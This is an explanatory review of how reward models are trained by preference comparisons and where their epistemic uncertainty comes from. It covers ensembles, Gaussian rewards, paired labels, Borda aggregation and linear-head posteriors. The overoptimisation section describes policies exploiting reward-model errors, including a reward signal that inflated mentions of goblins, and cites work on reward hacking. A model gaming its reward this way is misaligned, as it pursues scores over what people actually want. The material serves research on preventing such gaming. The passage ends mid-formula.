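# Epistemic uncertainty in reward models: theoretical accounts of where it comes from and how it behaves under preference optimisation

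## How reward models are trained and what they can be uncertain about

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y), which should be higher the more people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person (or another AI system) picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits requests for things like advice or a summary, where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two they like better.

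Learned reward models no longer supply all of the training signal. For mathematics and code, developers now often use verifiers, programs that check an answer against a known solution or run it against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria for a language model to mark, as a third option beside human feedback and verifiers. According to Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, RLHF with a learned reward model now serves mainly open-ended conversation, and their experiments suggest that it is hard to replace there. They trained a small language model on 5,000 prompts per run, varying the source of the reward. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, the model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 61.2% with chat prompts and a reward model, while no run that used only a verifier got above 35.1%. Another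 language model judged the answers, so part of the gain may come from agreement between that judge and the reward model.

Even in conversation, the plain scoring network has alternatives. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing it with a "generative" reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer under a rubric before scoring it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a generative judge, but trains it on preference pairs with a loss much like the standard one. The theory of the standard reward model probably applies better to the Step 3.5 Flash design than to DeepSeek's.

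### From a comparison to a reward

Training usually starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. That model writes two answers to a prompt, and a labeller marks one of them as better. To turn such marks into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a true reward r*(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y to y' with probability

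σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and the difference inside it is called the margin. A margin of 0 gives an even chance, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. The assumption is strong because it requires a single number to summarise what all the labellers think of an answer, and it requires margins to add up. If y leads y' by 1 and y' leads a third answer by 1, the model must give y an 88% chance of beating the third answer, even if people's actual choices differ.

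The reward model itself is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit its parameters by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, this is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

L(r) = − average over all comparisons of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

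A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum used to compute that average if the network scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 higher. In the second case, training adjusts the parameters to shrink or reverse the rejected answer's lead.

### From a reward to an optimised language model

The next step changes the language model, which in this role is called the policy. Let π(y | x) be the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference policy, the language model as it stood before this step. The usual aim is a high reward without too large a departure from the reference:

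maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy π matches the reference policy π_ref, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied.

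This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its highest, namely zero, when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Under it, the odds of y against y' are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(margin/β). Errors in the reward enter through the same exponential. At β = 0.1, a margin that is too high by 1 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

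Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers instead approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some developers omit the penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement learning experiments, and Yin and colleagues did so in theirs. Without the penalty, the formula for π* no longer applies, and the policy stays near the reference only because each update is small and training eventually stops.

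Best-of-n selection needs no further training. The reference policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The output moves away from the reference policy slowly as n grows. Gao and colleagues computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound and can exceed the true value. For example, if the reference policy always gives the same answer, choosing among n copies of it changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

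Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Conversely, any policy defines an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt (some papers write λ for β). The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss because both answers in a comparison share the same prompt. This leaves a loss on the policy's probabilities, which developers can minimise directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The policy still contains a reward model, and anything the comparisons left undetermined about the reward remains undetermined in it.

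The cancellation holds for any function C(x) of the prompt alone. Add C(x) to the reward, and every margin stays as it was:

[r(x, y) + C(x)] − [r(x, y') + C(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Adding a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change the loss, because the loss depends only on margins between answers to the same prompt. In the formula for π*, the factor exp(C(x)/β) cancels between the numerator and Z(x). Best-of-n also returns the same answer, since the rewards of all n candidates shift by the same amount. Comparisons between answers to one prompt can therefore teach a reward model the difference between two answers' rewards, but not the absolute level of either reward.

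### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Raising the reward helps only while the reward model accurately scores the answers the policy now produces. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small case of the mechanism. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced much of the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem with neither word. The words became more frequent during training, by nearly the same proportion whether or not anyone had asked for the personality. OpenAI did not specify whether a learned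 reward model produced the signal, and it published no measure of answer quality. The case therefore shows how optimisation amplifies a feature that a reward happens to favour, but not when the answers became worse overall.

An experimenter needs to know the true reward to find that point, but nobody can observe it in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and later fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same design with newer models to study how the amount of comparison data limits the gain. Their definition of overoptimisation is a little narrower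 because it requires the true reward to fall. They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall under direct methods such as DPO, so the problem can occur without a separate reward model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a missing theory

Overoptimisation would be easier to prevent if there were a reliable way to tell where the reward model's scores might be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true reward that more data or better assumptions could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the labels that remains even when the true reward is known. A standard reward model gives a preference probability for each pair of responses. It does not estimate how far off its scores might be, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

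Several methods estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In the most common, the ensemble, developers train several reward models for the same task and use their average score as the reward and the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Bayesian methods use a single network, often with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, and compute how much the reward varies across plausible weights. Developers can then lower the reward estimate where uncertainty is large before optimising it, a strategy called pessimism, or send the most uncertain pairs of answers to human labellers.

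The freedom to add C(x) can spoil such an estimate. Suppose one ensemble member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both give a margin of 1 and predict the same 73% preference for the first answer, yet the standard deviation of the raw scores is about 3.5 for each answer. If a developer builds an interval of one standard deviation around each mean reward and combines the extremes, the preference probability could lie between 0.2% and more than 99.9%. All of this apparent uncertainty comes from an offset that affects neither the loss nor the optimal policy. For this reason, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, add a term to the training loss of their ensembles that pulls rewards towards zero. They remark that practitioners often overlook this step.

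In February 2026, Yang and colleagues published a systematic comparison of four methods of this sort, none of which came out best throughout. In their paragraph on future work, they write that the theoretical mechanisms behind epistemic uncertainty in reward models "remain under-explored". No accepted theory explains why a given method's uncertainty is large for some answers and small for others, or establishes when a large uncertainty goes with a large error. Pessimism depends on that link between uncertainty and error, because penalising uncertain answers does little good if the reward model's worst errors are on answers with low estimated uncertainty.

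Work that uses uncertainty often takes this link for granted. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with an ensemble of networks that estimate the value of actions, explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error. Hahami and colleagues derive the size of a pessimistic penalty from first principles, but they take a probability distribution over the reward as given. They acknowledge that the variance of that distribution is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

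The uncertainty and the errors have five main possible sources. Some would explain why a method reports uncertainty, and others why it reports too little.

- Label noise can pass for ignorance, because a predicted preference near 50% may mean that people disagree about a pair and not that the reward model lacks data on it.
- A limited set of comparisons pins down some margins well and others hardly at all, depending on which answers it contains.
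- Training involves arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and reward models that perform alike on their training data can, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, give sharply different scores once the policy has moved away from that data.
- Reward models with the same data, the same pretrained network or the same false assumption can all make the same error, and an error that every ensemble member makes alike causes no disagreement.
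- An optimiser searches for high scores and so tends to pick answers whose reward the model overestimates, which makes the error on the chosen answers larger than the error on typical ones.

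## Noise in the labels and ignorance about the reward

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer one answer to another because it lacks data on the pair or because people are evenly split. More labels will help in the first case but not in the second, and the prediction alone does not show which case applies.

### Splitting the uncertainty of one label

Let p be the true probability that a labeller prefers answer y to answer y'. A method that estimates uncertainty produces a range of plausible values for p, for example one from each member of an ensemble. Write p̄ for their average. The label is 1 if the labeller picks y and 0 otherwise, and its total variance splits into two parts:

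p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part, the randomness that would remain if we knew p. The variance of p is the epistemic part, and it falls to zero as the plausible values of p converge.

Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, splits in the same way. For a yes-or-no label it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. The split is

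H(p̄) = average of H(p) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p)].

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the bracket measures epistemic uncertainty. The bracket is also the mutual information between the label and p, which is the average number of bits of information that one new label would provide about p.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, with margins of +3 and −3 for a pair. They predict 95% and 5%, so the average prediction is 50% and the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.28 bits are aleatoric and 0.72 epistemic. If both members have a margin of 0, the average prediction is still 50%, but the whole bit is aleatoric.

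These formulas concern the label, and what they imply about the reward depends on the statistical model. An appendix to *RewardUQ* sets out the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model with a deterministic reward function, in which all the randomness is in the labeller's choice. Someone who knew the true reward exactly could still not predict every label with certainty, but would have nothing left to learn about the reward. In this model, therefore, all aleatoric uncertainty is about the label, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

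This is why the spread of an ensemble's margins can count as epistemic uncertainty without further calculation. It also shows a weakness in treating a small margin as a sign of uncertainty, a shortcut that *RewardUQ* finds in some earlier work. If every plausible reward function gives the pair a margin of zero, the pair is a well-established tie.

Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the reward can also differ greatly in size. Two ensemble members with margins of 4 and 8 predict preference probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%. They nearly agree about the label, and the epistemic part of its variance is below 0.0001. But the policy depends on the margin, and with β = 1 the optimal odds in favour of the better answer are about 55 times higher under a margin of 8 than under a margin of 4. A method that measures only the uncertainty of the predicted preference would miss this disagreement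 about the reward.

### What a second label reveals

Suppose again that a reward model predicts 50% for a pair, and consider three possible cases. In the coin-flip case, every labeller picks at random. In the consensus case, every labeller prefers the same answer, but the reward model has no information about which one. In the two-camp case, half the population always prefers y and the other half always prefers y'.

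| | Coin flip | Consensus | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one label favours y | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two people agree | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that one person, asked twice, gives the same answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Aleatoric entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Epistemic entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the coin-flip case the reward model has correctly learned that p is 0.5, so the average entropy equals the total entropy and the epistemic part is zero. In the consensus case p is either 0 or 1, and both values have zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. The entries for two camps assume that the reward model has correctly learned the even split but is not given the labeller's identity. With that information, it could predict each label.

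During optimisation, it makes no difference which answer the policy gives for a coin-flip pair, but it may learn to give the answer that everyone dislikes for a consensus pair. A single further label on the consensus pair would prevent this. A pessimistic penalty should therefore apply only to the consensus pair.

With one label per pair, the data look the same in all three cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with X-rays. A model predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, either because the scans are ambiguous or because it cannot distinguish scans that clearly show the need for a cast from scans that clearly don't. If each scan comes with one doctor's verdict, the verdicts split evenly in both situations. A second, independent opinion on each scan reveals which situation it is, because doctors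 never contradict each other on clear-cut scans.

Two people who each independently choose y with probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If two labellers disagree on a share d of the pairs for which the reward model predicts the same p̄, then d/2 estimates the aleatoric variance and p̄(1 − p̄) − d/2 estimates the epistemic variance. For example, if the model predicts 50% for a thousand pairs and two labellers disagree on 300 of them, the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.10. The true preference probabilities in that group then have a standard deviation of about 0.32 around 50%, which means many of the pairs are far from tied.

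Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this idea. They train a network to predict two labels for the same input, then check whether its prediction of one label changes when it is given the other. The two labels are independent given p, so the prediction would not change if the network had p right. They prove that if the network's joint predictions are calibrated (the predicted frequencies match the actual ones), the covariance between the two predicted labels equals the variance of the true p among inputs the network treats alike.

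The resulting guarantee is rather loose. A variance of 0.001 implies that at least 95% of such inputs have a true p within 0.14 of the prediction. A variance of 0.01 widens this to 0.45, which excludes almost nothing when the prediction is 50%. For yes-or-no labels, Johnson and colleagues can also build valid intervals around an uncalibrated network's predictions, using a held-out set of doubly labelled inputs and no assumption about how p depends on the input. Single labels do not allow this, according to an earlier impossibility result they cite.

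They tested the method on small photographs with more than 50 human labels each, which let them compare estimated variance with actual squared error. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. The better of their two networks trained on label pairs estimated 0.054 when its error was 0.052. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The ensemble's error nearly tripled, to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The estimate from label pairs rose to 0.153, close to the actual error of 0.150. Reward models may behave differently from image classifiers, but the result shows that an ensemble's spread can miss most of what its members have failed to learn, even on test data that resemble the training data.

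Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory from two labels per input to any number k. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the spread of probabilities it predicts for a group of inputs matches the real spread of p in that group. The aleatoric term then equals the true average noise in the group, and the epistemic term equals the real variation of p within it. Two labels per input are enough for the variance split, while the entropy split generally needs more. For yes-or-no labels, their bound requires a moderate amount of data, roughly 1,000 inputs per group with two labels each, to estimate the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

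This defines epistemic uncertainty concretely as how much true preferences vary among pairs that the reward model does not distinguish. But the guarantee holds only on average over the group, and only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. An optimised policy produces different answers, so developers would need new double labels on those answers to keep the guarantee. Labels from two different people also cannot show whether annotators choose at random or fall into two groups with opposing preferences. To find out, developers would need to ask the same person the same question again, preferably after they have forgotten their first choice.

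Some preference datasets already contain several labels per pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard practice reduces split votes to a single majority label. This discards the disagreement rate, which the calculation above requires.

### Giving the reward its own noise

Developers can instead train on the proportion of votes, but a Bradley-Terry model represents a 60/40 split as a reward margin of 0.41, whatever its cause. Several researchers therefore treat the reward as noisy and train the network to output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian reward for each answer. The reward itself then carries aleatoric uncertainty. The more noise there is in the reward, the closer the predicted preference is to 50%.

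Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train a reward model, called URM, that predicts both a mean and a variance. They use HelpSteer 2, a dataset in which each answer is rated on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Because a rating is a direct observation of a reward's level, the network can, in principle, learn the mean from the centre of the ratings for similar answers and the variance from their spread. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train three URMs and take the largest gap between their rewards.

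Lou and colleagues intended the variance learned by each URM to capture noise in human preferences and the ensemble to capture the model's ignorance, but their own test did not separate the two well. They simulated unfamiliar data with multiplication problems using random numbers, and the learned variance was much larger on these than on ordinary prompts. The three examples in their appendix are correct products, such as 713 × 4104 = 2926152, which leave raters little to disagree about. The variance therefore apparently rises with unfamiliarity too, so it is useful as a warning signal, which is how they use it, but unreliable as a measure of disagreement among raters.

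Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn Gaussian rewards from comparisons alone. Their model, PURM, predicts a preference by averaging σ(z) over a Gaussian z. The mean of z is the difference between the two reward means, and its variance is the sum of the two reward variances. Lower variance makes a prediction more confident, so training shrinks the variance when a label agrees with the order of the means and increases it when a label contradicts that order.

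PURM's uncertainty score for an answer is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the score rose until about half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. They also tested mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data, on which the score rose from 0.031 to between 0.046 and 0.065. They present these results as evidence that PURM detects both kinds of uncertainty. It does respond to both, but the score rises with either kind, so a high score doesn't show whether more data would help. Part of the response to reversed labels need not involve the learned variance, because contradictory labels push the margins towards zero, and distributions whose means are close together overlap more even if their widths stay the same.

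Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine a Gaussian reward. In their model, an answer with mean r and standard deviation s beats one with r' and s' with probability

Φ((r − r') / √(s² + s'²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a constant to both means changes nothing, as with Bradley-Terry. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number c also changes nothing, because c cancels in the fraction. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% preference, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. No amount of comparison data can favour one description over the other.

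Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so by the same algebra c can vary from prompt to prompt. A larger standard deviation on one prompt than on another therefore need not reflect any difference in how much people disagree. If a developer subtracts a multiple of s from r to be cautious, the choice of c does not affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt. But under a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so c changes how strongly the policy favours high-reward answers.

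PURM avoids the exact form of this problem because it passes the noisy margin through the logistic function, which has a fixed scale, so multiplying everything by c changes its predictions. But each comparison still gives only one probability, which depends on two unknowns, the difference in means and the total variance. A noiseless margin of 1 and a mean margin of 2 with a total variance of 8 both give a probability of about 73%. Separating the two unknowns takes many comparisons that share answers, or a network that generalises correctly from one pair to another.

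The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two "anchor" labels for single answers, which record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). The Gaussian assumption gives r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂, two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

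With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If it clears the low threshold only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

In a simulation, the two-anchor model recovered both the mean and the variance, and it outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences. It is less clear what the variance represents on those datasets, because Fang and colleagues produced the anchor labels automatically, by taking scores from an external reward model or from language-model judges and cutting them at two quantiles. An answer with a fixed score either clears a threshold or does not, so the true probability is 0 or 1. Any variance the network learns from those labels reflects its failure to predict the scorer, which is epistemic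 uncertainty. For the anchors to measure human disagreement, each answer would need several human ratings.

### One reward for people who differ

In the two-camp case, the labels look random only because nobody recorded who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for unrecorded influences on the labels, such as the labeller's identity, circumstances or standard of judgement. A reward model given only the text has to fit one reward function to everyone's labels, and with enough data it ends up ranking answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

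The result follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose that there is a finite set of answers, that every pair appears equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each answer any score. Let P(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and count a against itself as a tie. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one reward must leave the loss unchanged, which requires

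sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a, b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must receive a higher reward.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average share of wins to 70%, against 60% for A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

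The outcome also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If they leave out the comparisons of B with C, the same population puts A first, 0.41 ahead of both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, drawing on earlier work by Dai and Fleisig, points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the possible answers are practically unlimited and the model that writes them changes during data collection. The exact Borda result therefore describes an idealised dataset, but the dependence on which answers are compared is quite general.

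Preference learning also loses information about how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count converts each person's utility for an answer into its percentile among that person's utilities for all answers, then averages the percentiles over people. If utilities are roughly normal, percentiles change little at the extremes, so an extreme preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. In their example, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, US federal grants for students from poorer families, and preference learning gives these students too little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of students gain 1 unit from an answer that omits the grants and 20% gain 10 units from one that covers them. Covering the grants has the higher average benefit, 2 units against 0.8, but 80% of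 the labels are for the answer that omits them.

More labels do not correct this. Ensemble members trained on more comparisons would all approach the same Borda-ranked reward, so their disagreement would shrink while the error remained. This is one form of misspecification, since no single reward reproduces the choices in the A, B, C example. Predicting a distribution of rewards can at least show that people differ, but a Gaussian distribution learned from comparisons has the identification problem described above.

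### Objections to the distinction

Wimmer and colleagues (2023) object to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Such a measure should arguably be highest where there is no information, but mutual information is not. If a reward model has no information about p, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It is 1 bit in the consensus case, where the reward model has already excluded every value except 0 and 1. The epistemic term in the variance split is also lower in the first case (0.083) than in the second (0.25).

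The best defence of mutual information is that it measures how much we can expect to learn from one more label. In the consensus case one label settles the question, while under complete ignorance it moves the average estimate only from 1/2 to 2/3. Mutual information is therefore a sensible guide for choosing which pairs to label. Ahdritz and colleagues also show that, for a higher-order calibrated predictor, it corresponds to real variation in preferences. This defence works for data collection but not for pessimism, which requires an estimate of how wrong the reward might be. Mutual information can't provide that estimate, because its value between a preference label and p never exceeds 1 bit, however far apart the plausible margins are.

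Another objection applies to methods that train a network to output a whole distribution over p by minimising a loss on ordinary labels. Johnson and colleagues cite proofs by Bengs and colleagues (2022, 2023) that the loss in many such methods does not reward faithful estimates of uncertainty. If the loss depends only on the average prediction, every distribution with the right average has the same loss. If the loss is instead averaged over the distribution, it is lowest when all the weight is on a single value of p. For a pair whose labels split evenly, a distribution with half its weight on p = 0.9 and half on p = 0.1 has an average log loss of 1.74 bits, while one with all its weight on p = 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. Training on this loss therefore favours zero epistemic uncertainty even in the consensus case.

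Lou and colleagues encountered a similar problem. One of their training methods drew a reward at random from the predicted Gaussian and penalised its squared distance from the rating. The expected penalty is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so reducing the variance always lowers it, and in their runs the variance became very small. Fitting the Gaussian by maximum likelihood avoided this.

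Paired labels are the best answer to the objection from Bengs and colleagues, because a network that predicts two labels jointly achieves its lowest loss only if it gets the agreement rate right, and that rate depends on the variance of p. Ensembles and Bayesian methods avoid the objection differently, since their spread comes from varied training runs or a prior rather than from a loss that scores it. However, this does not guarantee that the spread is accurate. The ensemble in the photograph experiment did not have the faulty incentive, but it still underestimated its error by a factor of ten on the harder task.

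Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use these terms for more than two quantities, which makes the discussion incoherent. They propose starting from the decision that a prediction will inform. The two-camp case supports their argument. Its label noise is irreducible for a reward model that receives only the text, but disappears for one whose input also identifies whose preference it is predicting, even though the people are the same in both cases.

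The distinction can still be defended if its users state which inputs the model receives and whose preferences count. Ahdritz and colleagues do something similar when they define epistemic uncertainty relative to a group of inputs that the predictor treats alike. But defending it this way means accepting much of the complaint, because a figure for epistemic uncertainty then has no meaning apart from those choices. Preference optimisation involves deciding which answers the policy should make more likely, so the uncertainty that matters is about the margins between answers the policy might give. Uncertainty about a margin does little harm if the policy would never produce either answer.

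## Uncertainty from too few comparisons, when the features are fixed

How much a reward model can know about a margin depends on the comparisons in its training data. The theory of this dependence is nearly complete for one simple kind of reward model, whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features:

r(x, y) = θ · z(x, y) = θ₁z₁(x, y) + … + θ_d z_d(x, y).

The d features in z describe the answer, and training changes only their coefficients, θ. For language models, researchers usually take z from the last layer of a pretrained network, which gives a few thousand numbers with no obvious individual meaning. The only unknowns in the reward are then the d coefficients, and fitting them to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression.

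### What each comparison adds

Write Δ = z⁺ − z⁻ for the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected answer, so that the margin is θ · Δ. Suppose that before seeing any data we give each coefficient a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of θ is, up to a constant,

J(θ) = − Σ log σ(θ · Δ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all comparisons. This function has a single minimum, θ̂, which is the fitted reward model. The posterior is narrow if J rises steeply on either side of θ̂ and wide if J is nearly flat there, so the uncertainty depends on the second derivatives of J. The second derivative of −log σ(m) is σ'(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). By the chain rule, each comparison adds σ'(θ̂ · Δ)ΔΔᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and the prior adds λ times the identity matrix I:

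H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, with w = σ'(θ̂ · (z⁺ − z⁻)).

The Laplace approximation replaces J with the quadratic that has the same minimum and the same curvature there. The posterior is then Gaussian, with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Since a reward is θ · z, its posterior standard deviation is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). This method is the Bayesian linear head, one of the four that *RewardUQ* compares. With a single feature, H is a number and the coefficient's standard deviation is 1/√H, so H measures how much information the comparisons and the prior supply.

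The weight w is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.045 at a margin of 3 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so five or six comparisons at a margin of 3 give as much information as one near tie. Near ties are more informative even though their labels are the noisiest, because a small change in the margin shifts the preference probability most when the answers are nearly tied. The information in a label is the square of the shift per unit of margin, divided by the label's variance. Both the shift and the variance equal σ'(m), so the information does too. At a margin of 6 the label is almost certain in advance, as it would be at a margin of 7, so it barely helps to tell the two margins apart. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, criticise an earlier method for comparing a carefully chosen answer with a random one, because labellers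 will nearly always prefer the first and their choice reveals little.

Near ties are the most informative comparisons only when the feature difference Δ is held fixed. Information also grows with the square of Δ, so comparing two identical answers gives no information, even though they are perfectly tied. If one feature has a true coefficient of 1, the most informative pairs differ by about 2.4 in that feature, so the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

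The labels affect H only through the fitted margins. H contains no term for how well the fitted rewards explain the labels, so the estimated uncertainty can be low even when the reward model fits them badly.

### An example with two features

Suppose that the features are accuracy and length, and that λ = 1. The developers have 1,000 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in accuracy but not in length, and 10 between answers that differ by 1 in length but not in accuracy. All are near ties, so w = 0.25. No comparison mixes the two features, which makes H diagonal, with entries

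1,000 × 0.25 + 1 = 251 for accuracy and 10 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.5 for length.

The posterior standard deviations are 1/√251 = 0.063 for the accuracy coefficient and 1/√3.5 = 0.53 for the length coefficient. If two answers are equally accurate but differ by 4 in length, the standard deviation of their margin is 4/√3.5 = 2.14. An error of that size would change the estimated preference from 50% to 89%.

No number of extra comparisons of the first kind would help. Ten more near-tied comparisons between answers that differ by 4 in length would add 40 to the length entry and reduce the margin's uncertainty from 2.14 to about 0.61.

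The prior matters little for accuracy, but it supplies 1 of the 3.5 units of information about length. With λ = 0.1, the uncertainty for the pair that differs by 4 in length would be 2.48, and with λ = 10 it would be 1.13. So in directions with little data, the reported uncertainty partly reflects the developers' choice of λ. In *RewardUQ*'s formulas, the training objective averages the loss over n comparisons while H sums it, so the same λ implies a prior n times as precise in the training objective as in H.

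### A bound on the error

A posterior describes what someone with the right model and prior should believe. It does not guarantee how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones, θ*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove such a guarantee for coefficients fitted by maximum likelihood. Let Σ be the average of ΔΔᵀ over n comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

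‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²].

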